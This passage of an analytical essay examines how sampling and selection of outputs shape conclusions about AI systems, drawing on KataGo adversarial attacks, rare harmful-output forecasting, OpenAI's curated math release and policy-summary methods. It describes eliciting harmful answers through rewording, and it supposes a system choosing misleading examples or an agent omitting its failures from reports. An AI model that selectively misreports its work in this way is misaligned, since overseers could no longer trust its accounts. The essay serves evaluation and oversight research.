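| 2022 | original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | original ring attacker | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on rings | retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, trained on rings | retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on rings | attacker with a new trick | 512 | 91% |
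| May 2024, trained on rings | retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| 2022, after nine rounds of defence | new ring attacker | 512 | 81% |

Wang and colleagues found that the defences made attacks harder, since their attacker needed more computing power for each gain against a defended network. They think much more training of this kind might make attacks take too much computing power to be practical. But the network in the last row had lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it trained with, so a tester who sampled only known attacks would have judged it nearly safe. The new attacker that beat it used less than 5% of the computing power used to train the network. The newest version in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how well later versions of KataGo resist such attacks.

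### Forecasting from the largest probabilities

Even when future inputs resemble the sampled ones, counting harmful answers discards information. A language model usually gives varying answers to the same query, so a query that has only produced harmless answers may still have some chance of producing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Their method measures it for each query in a small sample and uses the largest values to predict the highest value in a much bigger set of queries.

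Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold, a pattern that extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, leads one to expect under fairly general conditions. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Another tenfold step brings it to about 2.7 and the next to about 1.8. So the worst query in 100,000 should produce the behaviour about one time in 60, though nothing in the sample came close to that. In practice, the researchers fit a line to the ten largest values, having transformed them so that the pattern becomes straight:

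ln(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b, where score = −ln(−ln p)

In their main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence rather than of harmful answers in general.

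The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the sampled queries, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

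In a smaller test, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers. All these tests drew the small sample and the large set from the same source. Jones and colleagues say they didn't study changes in the kind of query, so their method doesn't protect against a surprise like KataGo's.

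### Making rare outputs common

Another approach, called *importance sampling*, is to change the system so that it misbehaves more often and then correct for the change. Suppose a particular harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in an altered copy. The observer counts each such answer from the copy as 1/1,000 of a case, the ratio of the two probabilities. If 500 answers from the copy include the harmful one 50 times, those add up to 0.05 of a case, and dividing by 500 gives the original rate of 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would probably not have included the harmful answer at all.

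In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make the altered copy by adding a "harmful" direction to the model's internal activity while it writes. They tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, choosing the most likely word at each step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling matched the rates from those 10,000 answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. A second model judged which answers were harmful, so its mistakes carry over into the estimates.

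This method estimates the rate of harmful answers in any wording, whereas Jones and colleagues relied on fixed sentences. It also shows that rewording a query can greatly change the rate. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% with the worst rewording. Ten thousand samples were too few to check the lower figure, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful answers.

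Importance sampling can go wrong when the altered copy makes only some of the original's failures more likely. The observer then rarely sees the others, so the estimate is usually too low. Occasionally one of them does appear, with a huge weight, and makes the estimate far too high. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to prevent this by retraining the copy towards the rare event while holding it back whenever the weights become too uneven. They tested the method on more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2, with probabilities as low as one in a billion.

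The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for the events that were easiest to verify, which had probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, even counting the retraining. On GPT-2, 128 samples gave estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs, averaged over events rarer than 10⁻⁷. Checking the spread of the estimates takes many samples, so both models tested were small by current standards.

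*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains agents so that an extreme-value method can forecast their worst risks. The paper's objection to importance sampling is that it causes many failures during the evaluation itself, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. The danger is small for a model that only writes text in a laboratory, but much greater for an agent that can act on real computers.

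### Estimates from inside the model

All these methods still have to produce the rare behaviour or something close to it. That may be impossible in practice even when the behaviour's probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into a 256-digit binary number. Finding an input that produces a chosen number is infeasible, but one can estimate the chance of getting that number by treating the function's output as random.

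They tested whether a similar shortcut works for small language models with one, two and four layers. Each model received random strings of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and output the token with the highest probability of coming next. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular rare token. The researchers ran about four billion random inputs to get the true rates, then chose tokens with rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

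The main internal method records the model's activity just before it picks its answer, and splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real records into about four billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the rare token. This helps when the token requires an unusual value in both parts. Suppose each value occurs once in 10,000 inputs. The sample would contain each one six or seven times, but almost certainly never both together. If the parts are independent, the combined rate is 1 in 100 million. But uncorrelated parts may not be independent, in which case the estimate is wrong.

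Wu and Hilton penalised an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The internal method did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling, which here searched for inputs that trigger the token, did better than both. The penalty is undefined for an estimate of zero, so the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula they had fitted using the true probabilities. This weakens the comparison, because nobody would have those probabilities in a real case.

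*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) revisits the same models and tokens with a score that can handle zeros. Without the adjustment, the input search often found nothing for the rarest tokens and returned zero. The older internal method never returned zero, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

They also propose a new internal method that moves towards the rare event in stages. A chance of one in a billion is the same as nine successive chances of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate. The new method's estimates were closer to the truth overall but varied more from token to token. When the score penalised high and low guesses about equally, the new method came first for the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the older internal method for the two-layer model. When the score penalised low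 guesses much more, the older method came first because it tends to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might therefore reasonably choose the older method, even though it is less accurate overall.

Wu, one of the researchers behind the original benchmark, argues in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025) for calculating a network's behaviour from its structure, because sampling can show that a network has some property without showing why. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates the average output of networks with random weights in this way, though these are far simpler than a trained language model. For these networks, matching the accuracy of sampling could serve as a standard for an explanation.

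The more immediate limit for someone reconstructing a strategy is that every method beyond counting requires the user to specify which token, sentence or kind of harm to look for. Before 2022, nobody would have thought to look for rings of stones. Of these methods, only the Good-Turing estimate gives any information about behaviour that nobody has named. Most of the others also need access to the model's internals, which outsiders often don't have.

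## How the choice of examples changes the conclusion

Outsiders can rarely sample a system's outputs at random. They usually see games that a company chose to publish or examples that an algorithm ranked highest. The same outputs can be strong evidence for an account of the system's strategy or no evidence at all, depending on how they were selected. A puzzle with three numbers shows how big the difference can be.

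### Three numbers and two rules

A computer program has a secret set of whole numbers between 1 and 100. An observer learns that 10, 30 and 60 belong to the set and considers two candidates that both contain these numbers: the multiples of ten, of which there are 10, and the even numbers, of which there are 50.

Suppose the program drew the examples at random from the secret set, with repeats allowed. If the set is the multiples of ten, the chance of drawing exactly these three in this order is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. If the set is the even numbers, it is 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/50, or 1 in 125,000. The examples are 125 times as likely if the set is the multiples of ten, because three random even numbers would rarely all end in zero.

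Now suppose someone picked three numbers between 1 and 100 without regard to the set, and the program then labelled each "in" or "out". The chance of picking 10, 30 and 60 is the same whatever the set is, and both candidate sets contain all three numbers, so the examples favour neither.

When the three numbers are picked blindly, the fact that they all end in zero doesn't favour the multiples of ten overall, because the "in" labels favour the even numbers by the same factor. Three blind picks are all even one time in 8 and all multiples of ten one time in 1,000, so three "in" labels favour the even numbers by 125 to 1. The zeros then favour the multiples of ten by 125 to 1, which cancels this out.

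The analysis comes from the psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) builds on it and uses the terms *strong sampling* for drawing examples from the true set and *weak sampling* for picking them blindly and labelling them afterwards. In both cases, the result only multiplies the observer's initial odds. Under strong sampling, someone who initially thought the even numbers ten times as likely as the multiples of ten would end up favouring the multiples of ten by 12.5 to 1.

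The same reasoning works for other selection rules. Let r(x) be how often the system produces output x if some account is right, and s(x) the chance that the selector passes x on. Then

share of x among the outputs shown = r(x)s(x) / Σ r(y)s(y)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. If the selector treats all outputs alike, s cancels and the observer sees the true rates. But suppose the secret set is the even numbers, and whoever passes on the examples likes round numbers and drops the rest. Each multiple of ten then makes up a tenth of what the observer sees, just as it would if the set contained nothing else. The odds of 125 to 1 shrink to even odds, though the three numbers are the same as before.

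People only sometimes adjust their conclusions for how the examples were chosen. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people favoured the smaller set more often when he told them that the examples came from the true set, though not consistently. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, people saw groups of similar numbers, such as 60, 52, 57 and 55, and generally doubted that a number more than two or three outside the range belonged with them. That conclusion is reasonable when the examples are random members of a set, but not when they are four outputs that a developer picked because they looked alike.

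### AlphaZero's published games

Developers usually publish their best results. In December 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. It had played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, winning 28 and drawing 72. The paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), printed ten of the games, all wins for AlphaZero. Readers therefore saw more than a third of the wins and none of the draws.

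Suppose, for illustration, that AlphaZero pushed a rook's pawn towards the enemy king in 60% of its wins and 20% of its draws. Someone who studied only the wins would think it did this in 60% of its games. Since 28% of the games were wins and 72% were draws, the rate over the whole match would be 0.28 × 60% + 0.72 × 20%, or about 31%. They also couldn't tell whether the pawn push helped AlphaZero win, because they would have no draws to compare with the wins.

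The journal version of the paper, published in 2018, reported a longer match of 1,000 games, of which AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. This time DeepMind released 210 games against Stockfish and 20 highlights chosen by the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler. The 210 games are much better evidence of how AlphaZero usually plays than the highlights are. A grandmaster choosing memorable games is likely to prefer ones with spectacular sacrifices, so an account based on the highlights partly describes his taste.

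Sadler and Natasha Regan went on to write *Game Changer* (2019), which describes AlphaZero as a player that gives up material for lasting activity, advances its rook's pawn to cramp the enemy king, and restricts the opponent's pieces. DeepMind gave them access to more than 2,000 unpublished games, so they based their account on far more than the highlights. Their readers have weaker evidence, because they mostly see the games that the book uses to illustrate these themes. Readers could check the claim about the rook's pawn by counting how often AlphaZero and Stockfish each advance it in all 210 released games, including the draws, and comparing the rates.

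### Four thousand problems, ten sets of prompts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 of the mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, and disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 research problems. Some reports give a lower total because OpenAI removed three manuscripts the next day over a sign error in a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI also revised another fourteen.

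Results should be counted by family rather than by manuscript, though. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the families and solutions to special cases for another 27%. It also reports that about 42% of the families come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Only ten families come with the prompts that OpenAI gave the model and a condensed version of its reasoning.

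| | Number | Share of the problems posed |
|---|---|---|
| Problems posed | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Families of published results | 372 | 9% |
| Claimed full solutions | about 234 | 6% |
| Families with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 4% |
| Families with prompts and condensed reasoning | 10 | 0.25% |

According to Chip's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026), OpenAI's staff picked the results that they thought especially significant, so the 9% may not be the model's success rate. The model may have solved other problems in ways that nobody considered worth publishing. Leech and colleagues treat the 9% as a success rate when they compare it with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but that comparison would also require similar problems and the same filter in both cases.

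Some of the most striking results may not belong in the fraction. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* names two exceptions to the standard procedure: a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are distributed, and a proof of part of the Hodge conjecture. People also edited the zeta paper to make it more readable, so its style is weak evidence of how the model writes.

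The reported computing time has a similar problem, because it covers only the results OpenAI published. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. If the model spent just as long on each of the other problems, the whole exercise took about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each published family.

Reports also differ on how many prompts OpenAI published. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* cites *Scientific American* as saying there were none. Leech and colleagues, writing four days after the release, count ten and link to OpenAI's repository for them. On either count, at least 362 families came without prompts. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just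 posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results.

Anyone who wants to know how the model does mathematics has only ten condensed accounts to work from. OpenAI chose which ten problems to include, and a person or a program decided what to keep from the reasoning on each. Leech and colleagues object to calling these summaries "reasoning traces". They estimate, very roughly, that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, so even a 10,000-token summary would be at most 1% as long as the original. False starts are an obvious thing to cut, so a reader who sees none in a summary can't conclude that there were few.

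Readers can make similar mistakes with the finished papers. Only 78 of the 372 families are counterexamples, in which the model disproves a general claim by finding a case where the claim fails. The model might prefer general arguments, but the low number might equally reflect the problems OpenAI posed, or a belief among its staff that counterexamples are less significant. Readers would need the attempts that OpenAI left out to tell these explanations apart.

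OpenAI's reports vary in how precisely they describe the selection of results. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on all ten problems of First Proof, a set of research questions that mathematicians had written as a test. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) discloses that people chose some of the answers as the best of a few attempts. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results". The programmer Simon Willison noted in his link blog of 1 August 2026 that OpenAI gave a cost of under $2,000 for each problem but didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

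A fixed list of problems removes part of this difficulty, because everyone can see which ones a model failed to solve. The research organisation Epoch AI gives this as one purpose of its collection of open problems, writing in *About FrontierMath* that such a list can supply "something of a 'denominator'" for AI results in mathematics. Such a list still doesn't show how the model approached the problems it solved.

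### Labels from the strongest examples

Researchers who study the internals of language models often let an algorithm choose their examples. A neuron produces a number, its activation, for each token the model reads. Researchers also extract *features*, patterns of activity spread over many neurons, which have activations too. To find out what a neuron or feature responds to, researchers run the model on a large collection of text and use a program to rank the passages by activation. A person or another language model then reads the top 20 or so and writes a label such as "legal language" or "names of cities".

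Suppose a neuron is active on 100,000 passages. The 1,000 strongest activations all come from passages that name a chess opening, and the other 99,000 come from passages about plans of any kind. A researcher who labels the neuron from its top 20 passages would label it "chess openings", which is wrong for 99% of the passages where it is active. A random sample of 20 active passages would usually include no chess openings.

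Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of a language model Google released in 2018. The sentences that most activated a neuron often shared an obvious theme. But when the researchers searched a different collection of text, the same neuron's top sentences often shared a different theme. The network hadn't changed, so each theme partly reflected the text being searched.

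A common remedy is to divide the activations into bands from weak to strong and draw examples from each, and to include passages where the neuron is inactive. Another language model then tests the label by using it alone to predict which held-out passages will activate the neuron. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that labels based only on the top examples tended to be too narrow. Labels from a broader sample described the weaker activations better, but sometimes described the strongest ones less well.

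Researchers who sample in bands can also correct for selection if they know each band's size. Suppose a researcher draws ten passages from the chess neuron's top 1,000 and ten from the other 99,000. The label "chess openings" fits all of the first ten and none of the second ten, so it is right for half the sample. Weighting each band by its share of the passages gives an overall estimate of 1% × 100% + 99% × 0%, or 1%. This is the same correction as in importance sampling, which the previous section described for rare outputs. It can't correct a sample that contains only the top 20, because the other passages had no chance of selection.

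The top examples may still be the right ones for some purposes. A strong activation often influences what the model does next more than a weak one does, so a researcher who wants to know when a neuron matters most has good reason to start with the top examples. But it is a mistake to treat the resulting label as a description of everything the neuron responds to. It would be a similar mistake to conclude that KataGo plays Go badly after studying only its games against the ring attacker.

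### When the system chooses

Sometimes the system itself selects the outputs. A language model may describe its own work and pick a few cases to illustrate it, or a coding agent may finish a long job by reporting what it did. How useful the examples are then depends on why the system chose them.

The best case is a sample chosen by a helpful teacher. Shafto and colleagues tested how people choose and interpret teaching examples with a game. One player knows where a rectangle is on a board and marks points inside or outside it for another player. Seventy-three students played one or both roles, always without a real partner. Teachers strongly preferred the corners for points inside the rectangle. After an adjustment for area, 87% of these points were in the corners, where 50% would indicate no preference. Teachers put nearly all the outside points close to the rectangle's edge.

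The learners' guesses depended on where they thought the points came from. When they believed a teacher had chosen two points inside the rectangle, they tended to draw a rectangle with those points near its corners. Learners who had picked the points themselves showed no significant tendency to do this.

In the model that Shafto and colleagues propose, a teacher who wants to convey hypothesis h picks data d according to how strongly the data would make a learner believe h:

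P(teacher shows d | h) ∝ P(learner believes h | d)^α

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher prefers the most helpful data, and the researchers fixed it at 1. The learner knows the teacher chooses data this way, the teacher knows that the learner knows, and so on.

In the number puzzle, suppose the learner sees only the number 10 and initially considers the even numbers and the multiples of ten equally likely. If the program drew 10 at random from the set, the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the multiples of ten. But a helpful teacher of the even numbers tends to avoid 10, because it suggests the wrong answer. If the learner takes this into account, the odds rise to 25 to 1. If the teacher anticipates that and the learner adjusts again, they rise to 105 to 1. If this reasoning continues indefinitely, the teacher of the even numbers never shows a multiple of ten, so a single example is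 enough to identify the set.

Teaching is efficient because learners assume that the teacher chose informative examples. Researchers have used this with AI systems, for example by picking AlphaZero positions to teach to grandmasters. But the same assumption can make learners explore less, even when the teacher is honest. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) argue that teaching narrows the range of hypotheses that children consider. In their experiments, preschoolers explored a toy less, and discovered fewer of its other functions, after an adult had deliberately taught them one function. The children had reason to think that a helpful adult would have shown them anything else worth knowing. For the same reason, people who ask an AI system to explain itself may stop investigating it.

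A system with a reason to mislead can exploit an observer who assumes its examples were chosen to teach. If its true set is the even numbers and it wants the observer to believe the set is the multiples of ten, it will show 10, 30 and 60. The observer then becomes more confident in the wrong answer than one who assumes the examples were drawn at random.

Allowing for a modest chance of deception greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system whose rule is "even numbers" would show only multiples of ten to mislead, and otherwise expects random draws. Three multiples of ten now favour "multiples of ten" over "even numbers" by about 9 to 1 instead of 125 to 1. A thousand more wouldn't push the odds above 10 to 1, because a misleading system could supply those too. The observer can only do better by finding evidence that the system isn't misleading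 them or by preventing it from choosing the examples, for instance by drawing at random from records that it can't alter.

This can matter even if the system has no plan to deceive. If a developer trains an agent on whether people approve of its reports, and people prefer reports of success, the agent may learn to leave out its failures. An observer would then see much the same selection as if the agent were hiding them on purpose.

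### What a publisher needs to disclose

In September 2026, OpenAI set up an advisory group of mathematicians to recommend how companies should publish results like these. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the group asked companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power they used. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* adds that it wanted computer-checkable proofs where possible. These disclosures would help other people repeat or verify a result. To correct for selection, readers need different information:

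- how many situations or problems the publisher tried, and where they came from;
- how many times the system tried each one, and how the publisher chose between attempts;
- who or what selected the published examples, what they were looking for, and whether the system had any part in it;
- what people cut or rewrote afterwards.

The number of attempts alone can change the picture completely. Suppose a publisher shows correct answers to 67% of its problems, having picked the best of five attempts at each. If the problems are equally hard, the attempts are independent and the publisher always recognises a correct answer, then each attempt succeeds with a probability p that satisfies

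1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.67

This gives p ≈ 0.20, so someone who uses the model once per problem should expect it to be right about a fifth of the time. A reader who doesn't have the figure of five can't calculate this and will probably expect 67%.

Other selection rules are harder to correct for. Nobody can turn "We chose the results that seemed most significant" into a probability of selection for each output, though it may be an honest description. A publisher who selects this way can add a random sample of everything the system produced, including failures. For OpenAI's release, that could mean the full records of 50 problems drawn at random from the 4,000. OpenAI published results on about 9% of the problems, so the sample would probably include only four or five of those. The rest would show what the model does when it fails or when its answer is too dull to publish, and readers currently have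 almost no evidence about either. Outsiders should draw the sample from a complete list of the problems so that readers don't have to take the publisher's word that it was random.

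## Choosing examples that teach people an agent's strategy

Most of a random sample of an agent's outputs may reveal little about its strategy. A self-driving car can spend an hour stuck in traffic, so somebody who watches ten random minutes of its driving may never see it react to a pedestrian. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to pick a few examples that teach viewers as much as possible about an agent. They call the result a *policy summary*, a small set of situations or trajectories that shows people how the agent behaves overall. Viewers can't tell from a summary how often the agent does anything, but they may see how it acts in situations that a random sample of the same size would probably miss.

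### Scoring situations by what is at stake

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, start from the idea that a situation is worth showing if a wrong decision there would be costly. Their method needs access to the agent's *action values*. The action value Q(s, a) is the agent's own estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its usual policy. The importance of a situation is the gap between the best and the worst of these values:

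I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose an agent playing Pac-Man reaches a junction where it values going left at 10 and going right at 9.5. The importance is the difference, 0.5, so the choice hardly matters. At another junction, a ghost is close on one side, and the values are 4 and −6. The importance there is 10, so this junction is much more likely to appear in the summary.

The program runs the agent through a number of games (50 in the experiments) and calculates the importance of every situation. It keeps a list of at most k situations (here k was 5). Once the list is full, a new situation replaces the least important one on it only if the new one is more important. Each situation comes with a 40-step clip, including ten steps after it, so that viewers can see what led to the decision and what resulted from it.

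To stop clips from overlapping, the program skips the next 50 steps after adding a situation. If it adds a situation of importance 5 and one of importance 10 comes up 20 steps later, it misses the more important one. With 50 games to choose from, though, a similar situation will probably turn up again.

Clips that are spaced apart can still be alike, so a summary might show five nearly identical escapes from a ghost. Amir and Amir therefore wrote a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares the importance of each new situation only with that of the most similar one already on the list. Suppose the list contains two ghost escapes, with importance 10 and 9, and one moment of importance 3 in which Pac-Man eats a power pellet (which lets it eat ghosts for a while). A new ghost escape scores 8. The basic version would replace the pellet moment with this third escape. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV leaves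 the list unchanged because 8 is lower than the score of the most similar escape. Someone still has to choose a measure of similarity, which raises the same difficulty as sorting outputs into kinds for the Good-Turing estimate.

### What the score leaves out

A summary of this kind leaves out an agent's habits in low-stakes situations. For example, an agent might turn left whenever its options are about equally good. That could be the most useful single fact for predicting its moves, but those situations all score close to zero. The omission is harmless in Pac-Man, but it would matter more for a cleaning robot that always takes the noisy route past a sleeping baby, if its reward depends only on clean floors. The formula measures how much is at stake for the agent's reward, and viewers may care about other things.

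The formula also relies on the agent's estimates. If an agent doesn't recognise a danger, it will value all its options about equally, and the program will skip the situation. So a summary can leave out the mistakes that viewers most need to know about. KataGo estimated a high chance of winning until just before the ring attacker captured its stones, so a summary based on its estimates would probably have skipped most of the moves that lost the game. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognise important situations, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents. This wouldn't help if all of them missed the same dangers.

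Another problem is that the worst action is often irrelevant. In chess, some legal move nearly always loses the queen, so the gap between the best and worst actions is large in almost every position. Some later versions use the gap between the best and second-best actions instead. If three actions have values of 10, 9.5 and −40, the original score is 50 and the later one is 0.5. The later score suits an agent that would never consider the terrible action, but the original is better if the viewer worries that the agent might take it.

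### Can viewers pick the better player?

Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average, respectively. Amir and Amir then tested their summaries on participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants watched summaries of two agents side by side, without seeing the scores, and chose which agent should play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

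In the first experiment, 40 people saw three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips, and the first clips from the agent's play, which are what someone would see by watching from the start until they ran out of time. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. For example, if people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, they would choose correctly about 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

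The advantage over random clips was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs, the 400-game agent against the 2,000-game agent. Participants found the two weaker agents hard to tell apart with any summary, and could easily tell the weakest from the strongest even with random clips. The opening clips were particularly misleading for the weakest and strongest agents. Participants often described the strongest agent's early play as risky, and one predicted that its risky turns would end its game first.

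A second experiment with 48 people compared both versions of HIGHLIGHTS with random clips. The odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with the basic version as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was significantly better than the basic version only when people compared the two weakest agents. In that comparison, many participants noticed that the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary showed the worse agent being eaten.

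People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the second experiment, they chose better with basic HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary think it is enough because they don't know what it left out.

Participants in these experiments judged which agent was better, which they could do by noticing that one agent ate ghosts and the other didn't. They didn't have to predict what either agent would do next, so the results don't show that anyone understood an agent's strategy.

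### Choosing examples for a particular kind of viewer

To choose examples that help viewers predict an agent's actions, it helps to know how viewers will generalise from what they see. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate Their Objectives*, Huang and colleagues (2017) assumed that people infer the agent's goals from its behaviour and then work out what an agent with those goals would do. The alternative is imitation, where viewers expect the agent to do what it did in similar situations. Lage and colleagues found that simulated viewers generally did best with examples matched to their own way of reasoning.

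The program selects the two kinds of summary differently. For viewers who infer goals, it chooses trajectories by how many reward functions they rule out. An action rules out any reward function under which another action would have been better. The program picks the trajectory that rules out the most reward functions, then the one that rules out the most of those remaining, and so on. Ideally, the agent's policy is optimal under every reward function that remains at the end, although more than one will remain, as with any inference from behaviour to reward. For viewers who imitate, the program adds one example at a time, each time choosing the one that leaves a simulated imitator with the fewest wrong predictions about the rest of the policy.

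Lage and colleagues then tested 147 people, again through Mechanical Turk. Each person saw one summary of one agent and predicted its actions in nine new situations. One agent chose among four treatments for simulated HIV patients. Participants saw each patient as a bar chart of blood-test results, with the disease and drug names disguised. The other agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles.

| Agent | Summary for imitators | Summary for goal-inferrers | Random guessing |
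|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

With the treatment agent, 78% of participants said they had looked for similar cases and only one described anything like a goal, so it makes sense that the summary for imitators worked better. With the grid agent, 27% described inferring a goal, 15% described imitation, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Those who inferred a goal got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for the imitators. This doesn't prove that inferring a goal improved predictions, since more attentive participants may have been better at both.

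The simulated viewers, given summaries designed for them, answered between 67% and 100% of the same test questions correctly. One reason people did much worse is that they looked at different features. The instructions said that the grid agent navigated only by tile colour, but some participants still decided it was heading for the centre of the screen. If a program picks the best examples for a viewer who considers only colour, a viewer who is thinking about positions will draw the wrong lesson from them.

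The study's design probably also favoured matching. The researchers tested one summary of each type for each agent, and picked summaries and test questions on which matching clearly helped the simulated viewers. Even so, people who had seen an optimised sample of 12 or 24 situations were wrong more than half the time.

### Showing where two agents disagree

Someone choosing between two agents only needs a good idea of where they differ. Separate summaries can show this poorly. Two competent agents will often have the same important situations and do the same sensible thing in them, so their highlights look alike even if they behave differently elsewhere.

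*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) presents a method that looks directly for differences between two agents. The program lets one agent play and checks at every step what the other would have done. When they disagree, it lets the second agent take over for a few steps and records where it ends up, then rewinds to the disagreement and continues with the first agent. It then repeats the procedure with the roles reversed.

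The program then decides which disagreements to show. It rescales each agent's action values to run from 0 to 1, and adds the two agents' estimates to get the value of a situation. The importance of a disagreement is the difference in value between the two situations where the agents end up. If two cars overtake on different sides and arrive at the same place, the importance is zero. If the first agent reaches a situation the agents value at 0.9 and 0.8, and the second reaches one they value at 0.4 and 0.3, the importance is 1.7 − 0.7 = 1.

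This formula works well when both agents place a higher value on the same outcome. It can fail when their goals differ. Suppose the first agent reaches an outcome that it values at 0.9 and the second agent values at 0.3, while the second reaches one that it values at 0.9 and the first values at 0.3. The agents differ on which outcome is better, but both outcomes have a total value of 1.2, so the formula gives the disagreement an importance of zero. A buyer comparing a fast car with a cautious one might find this disagreement more informative than any other.

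In the first of two experiments, 74 people compared three agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and a river. The best agent scored about 110,000 points on average, and the others about 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw disagreements identified the better agent significantly more often in all three pairings than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips. One HIGHLIGHTS clip showed the best agent's frog jumping between logs, and participants concluded that the agent was indecisive. This seems to have made the HIGHLIGHTS group's results much worse. Each summary had only five clips, so a single odd one could determine people's impression of the agent.

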